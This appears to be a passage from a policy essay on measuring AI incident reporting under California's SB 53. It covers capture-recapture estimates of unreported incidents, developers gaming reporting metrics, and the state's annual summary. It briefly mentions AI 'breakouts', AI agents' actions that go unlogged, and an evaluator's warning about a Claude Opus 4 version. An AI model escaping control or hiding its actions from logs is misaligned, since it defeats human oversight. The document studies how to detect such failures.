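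Proving that a company concealed something requires evidence of what it knew, and often someone willing to provide that evidence. SB 53 protects some employees who come forward, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not protect outside evaluators from retaliation.

Even a good list of incidents may not show why a company disclosed nothing. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that listed companies had disclosed to American investors. When a company hadn't disclosed the relevant risk, the researchers couldn't tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or the company had hidden the cost.

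### Estimating how many incidents are missing

Capture-recapture estimation, a method best known for counting wild animals, uses the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many cases are on neither. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in a year and outsiders find 10, with 4 incidents on both lists. Developers therefore reported 4 of the outsiders' 10 incidents, or 40%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 12 reports are 40% of the total, which must be 30:

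**12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30**

| | Found by outsiders | Missed by outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by developers | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Not reported | 6 | 12 (estimated) | 18 (estimated) |
| Total | 10 | 20 (estimated) | 30 (estimated) |

With such small numbers, the estimate is very uncertain. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, mentions Chapman's form, a standard correction for small counts. It would lower the total to about 28, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of 14 to 41. Officials already know of 18 different incidents, so the plausible range is 18 to 41, and developers could have reported anywhere from 29% to 67% of all incidents.

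The method also assumes that both lists cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident, and that officials correctly match records of the same event. It further assumes that an incident's presence on one list does not affect its chance of being on the other, and that all incidents are about equally easy to find. According to a 1995 review cited by *Counting the Uncounted*, these last two assumptions fail most often.

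If the lists depend on each other, the overlap changes and so does the estimate. With 12 reports from developers and 10 incidents found by outsiders, the results would be:

| Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | Estimated share reported by developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 20% |
| 4 | 30 | 40% |
| 8 | 15 | 80% |

Journalists often learn of an incident from the developer's own announcement. This increases the overlap, so developers appear to report more than they do. They could instead appear to report less than they do if outside researchers looked only for incidents that companies had not announced. The first problem seems more likely in AI, because an attack on another company is hard for developers or outsiders to miss.

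The estimate can also be too low because outsiders can't find incidents that never leave a developer's systems. Suppose there were 20 of these on top of the 30, and developers reported none of them. The estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, and developers would have reported 24% of incidents instead of 40%.

The result would not reveal the mistake. Theodoro tested a three-list version of the method on records of AI agents' actions, after deleting some records to imitate missing logs. When the deletions were independent, about 95% of the confidence intervals contained the true total. When actions that one list couldn't record were a fifth more likely to be deleted from the others, only 19% contained it, and the intervals were barely wider.

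Matching errors can be just as damaging. If officials miss one of the four matches, the estimated total rises from 30 to 40. In one of Theodoro's two test environments, matching records by what they described instead of by an exact identifier cut the share of correct intervals from 95% to 40%. An outsider's record won't usually include the developer's incident number, so officials may have to match incidents by date, model and victim.

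Existing public databases would make a poor second list without more work. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor, which also lists 5,312 hazards. The two databases define incidents slightly differently and sometimes combine several related events in one entry. They also rely on news coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies, as *Whose Risks Count?* acknowledges.

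A regulator could build a better list by recording how each outsider first learned of an incident and leaving out incidents they learned about from the developer. It could also make separate estimates for incidents that reached outside systems and those that didn't. If the matches are reliable, the regulator should treat the estimated total as a probable minimum, because the most likely remaining errors would make it too low.

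### How much other fields miss

Researchers have evaluated several older incident reporting systems by comparing official records with other sources. *Counting the Uncounted* cites research that found no matching police record for about two thirds of road injuries in Queensland, Australia. In France, researchers had to multiply the national police count by 3.4 to correct for missing injuries, which means the police had recorded less than a third of them.

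*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applied a version of capture-recapture to deaths at sea. Existing records contained an estimated 53–72% of fatal incidents but 62–81% of deaths, which suggests larger disasters were more likely to be recorded. AI incident lists probably have the same bias towards dramatic events. A regulator that relied on them could spend too much time on spectacular breakouts and too little on small failures that happen every week.

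These studies measure how much the records miss, but don't show whether anyone used the records well. What counts as good use depends on the scheme's purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists uses including preventing repeat failures, spotting new risks, checking safeguards and pricing insurance. An insurer may need hundreds of comparable reports to set a price, while one detailed report could be enough for an engineer to fix a test environment.

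SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for future laws, as Singer, Ziosi and colleagues explain. The incidents of summer 2026 influenced policy in California, but GovAI says the public learned of recent incidents through companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators. Little of that influence can therefore be attributed to compulsory reporting.

### Six measures and how to game them

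Whether a report changed a decision depends partly on what would have happened without it. Before opening a report, officials could write down what they plan to do, then record afterwards whether they changed their minds. At ten minutes per report, this would take five hours a year for 30 reports. It would work less well when officials first learn of an incident from the report, but the report's effect is usually obvious then.

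A regulator could combine this with a few measures for each duty:

| Duty | Measure | How someone could game it | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Decisions that used the document | Officials cite documents they barely read | Ask a sample of officials what they would have done without it |
| Documentation | Share of test results that an outsider can repeat | The developer publishes only simple tests | Let the regulator choose which results to repeat |
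| Incident reports | Time from event to detection | The developer reports only incidents it found quickly | Stage incidents and time the response |
| Incident reports | Share of reports that lead to a fix | The developer calls a reminder to staff a fix | Try to reproduce the original failure |
| Incident reports | Repeat failures | The developer describes each repeat as a new problem | Have the regulator classify the causes |
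| Evaluation access | Evaluator findings that changed a release | The developer leaves an easy fault for evaluators to find | Compare the finding with the developer's own earlier test results |

Detection times can mislead even if everyone reports honestly. In a scheme's first year, an incident that takes two years to discover can't yet appear in the figures, so detection looks fast. If the developer then improves its monitoring and searches its old logs, it may find incidents that began years earlier, which raises the average detection time. Staged incidents avoid this problem because testers know exactly when each one began.

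A high fix rate can also be a bad sign. Suppose one developer files 10 reports and fixes nine of the problems, while another files 40, including many near misses, and fixes 24. The first developer's fix rate is 90% and the second's is only 60%, but the second has fixed far more problems. Regulators should therefore read the fix rate alongside the number of reports and fixes, and avoid tying fines or rewards to any one measure.

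"Fix" needs a definition too. Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for analysing AI incidents afterwards. According to Mission Local, the outside investigators in the Hugging Face case agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had repaired the problem, so their report couldn't show whether the repairs worked.

The number of evaluator findings that changed a release is the hardest of the six measures to interpret. Apollo Research's warning about an early version of Claude Opus 4 would count, because Anthropic changed the model before releasing it. But a year with no such findings could mean that the models were safe, that the evaluators had poor access or that developers ignored what they found. An empty portal is ambiguous in the same way. Planting a known fault in a test model would help to explain a count of zero.

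The regulator should choose its measures before the first reports arrive. Baker recommended that the CMA evaluate its complex remedies through a case study. Her review cites the number of users and service providers as signs of open banking's success, but those figures don't measure how many customers got a better deal.

### California's annual summary

California's Office of Emergency Services must produce its first annual summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the Legislature as the recipient and gives no end date for the requirement. SB 53 also requires the office to send the summary to the Governor.

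According to the text of SB 53 on CounselStack, the office needs to include only "anonymized and aggregated information" in its summary about the incidents it has reviewed since the previous one. It must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security. It doesn't have to state how many reports arrived, how long developers took to detect incidents, or what anyone did in response.

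The word "reviewed" allows the summary to omit reports from the public, because officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. If 50 members of the public filed reports and officials reviewed none of them, the summary could leave them all out. Readers then couldn't tell that the public had noticed far more than developers had reported.

A more useful summary would give the number of reports from developers and from the public, how many the office reviewed, and how many led to a warning, an investigation or a fix that someone checked. If the office received no reports, it should explain how it looked for missing ones. SB 53 doesn't appear to prevent any of this. But there are so few developers that the office might have to publish ranges or combine two years of data to keep companies anonymous.

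The Attorney General must publish a separate summary of reports from employees, according to PolicyRisk. These reports could provide a second list for capture-recapture, but outsiders can't match incidents between two anonymised summaries. State officials would have to compare the original reports, and they should try, because an incident that an employee reported and the company didn't is strong evidence of either concealment or a disagreement about the threshold.

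The summary might not lead to any action. LawAI finds it unclear what consequences SB 53's reports will have. Before the first summary comes out, the Legislature could name a committee to hold a hearing on it each year and publish a response.

### Removing unused fields

If every field has a named user and a decision it should help with, we can find useless fields by asking those users. When officials close a report, they could mark which fields affected their decision. Each year, the body that maintains the schema would list the fields nobody had marked and invite objections.

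When there are few reports, a year without use is weak evidence that a field is useless. Suppose a field would change the decision in one report out of 50, and officials receive 30 reports a year. The chance that nobody uses the field is 55% in the first year (0.98³⁰) and still 16% over three years. A rule that removed every field after one unused year would therefore remove this field more often than not.

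The body that collects the reports should ask, for each question on the form, whether any plausible answer would change what an official does. Questions about rare but serious events pass this test. A question about the programming language of the test software probably fails, unless an official can describe an answer that would matter. Fields that link records, such as an incident number, should stay because officials need them to use the rest of the report.

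If a field fails the test, the body could make it optional in the next yearly release and remove it a year later. This would give anyone who relies on it time to object. The body should keep the old definition and answers so that it can restore the field without starting again. In California, only the legislature could remove any of the four items that SB 53 requires.

Removing a field saves money only if developers can stop collecting the information. If a developer needs the information for its own safety work, or another authority still requires it, removing the field may save only a few minutes per report.

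### Prevention and deterrence

The best objection to all this is that some of the most valuable effects of reporting leave little trace. If the duty to report leads a developer to find and fix a fault early, no official makes a different decision, and there may be no incident to report. The duty would look useless if we judged it only by officials' decisions.

The objection is right about the duty to report as a whole, and it is a good reason not to repeal a law just because few reports come in. It is less convincing for individual fields. A developer has much the same reason to prevent a breakout whether the incident form has eight questions or twenty. Anyone can also defend any field by saying that it might deter something, and showing that nobody uses the field would not disprove that claim.

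The usual way to measure deterrence is to compare companies that have a duty to report with companies that don't. But there are too few frontier developers for that comparison, and most of those that New York and Illinois will cover are already subject to California's law.

Evidence from inside companies is more promising. Developers could list the changes they made while preparing a report, such as an extra test or a delayed release. They would have an incentive to exaggerate, but dated documents would show whether each change came before or after work on the report began. From 2028, Illinois's auditors could check a few examples each year.

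Supporters of an unused field should also have to say what behaviour it is meant to change and where that change would show. They might argue, for example, that asking for the date of discovery encourages developers to improve their monitoring. If so, developers should get faster at noticing staged incidents. If they haven't after three years, supporters would need another reason to keep the field, such as helping officials check whether a report was on time.
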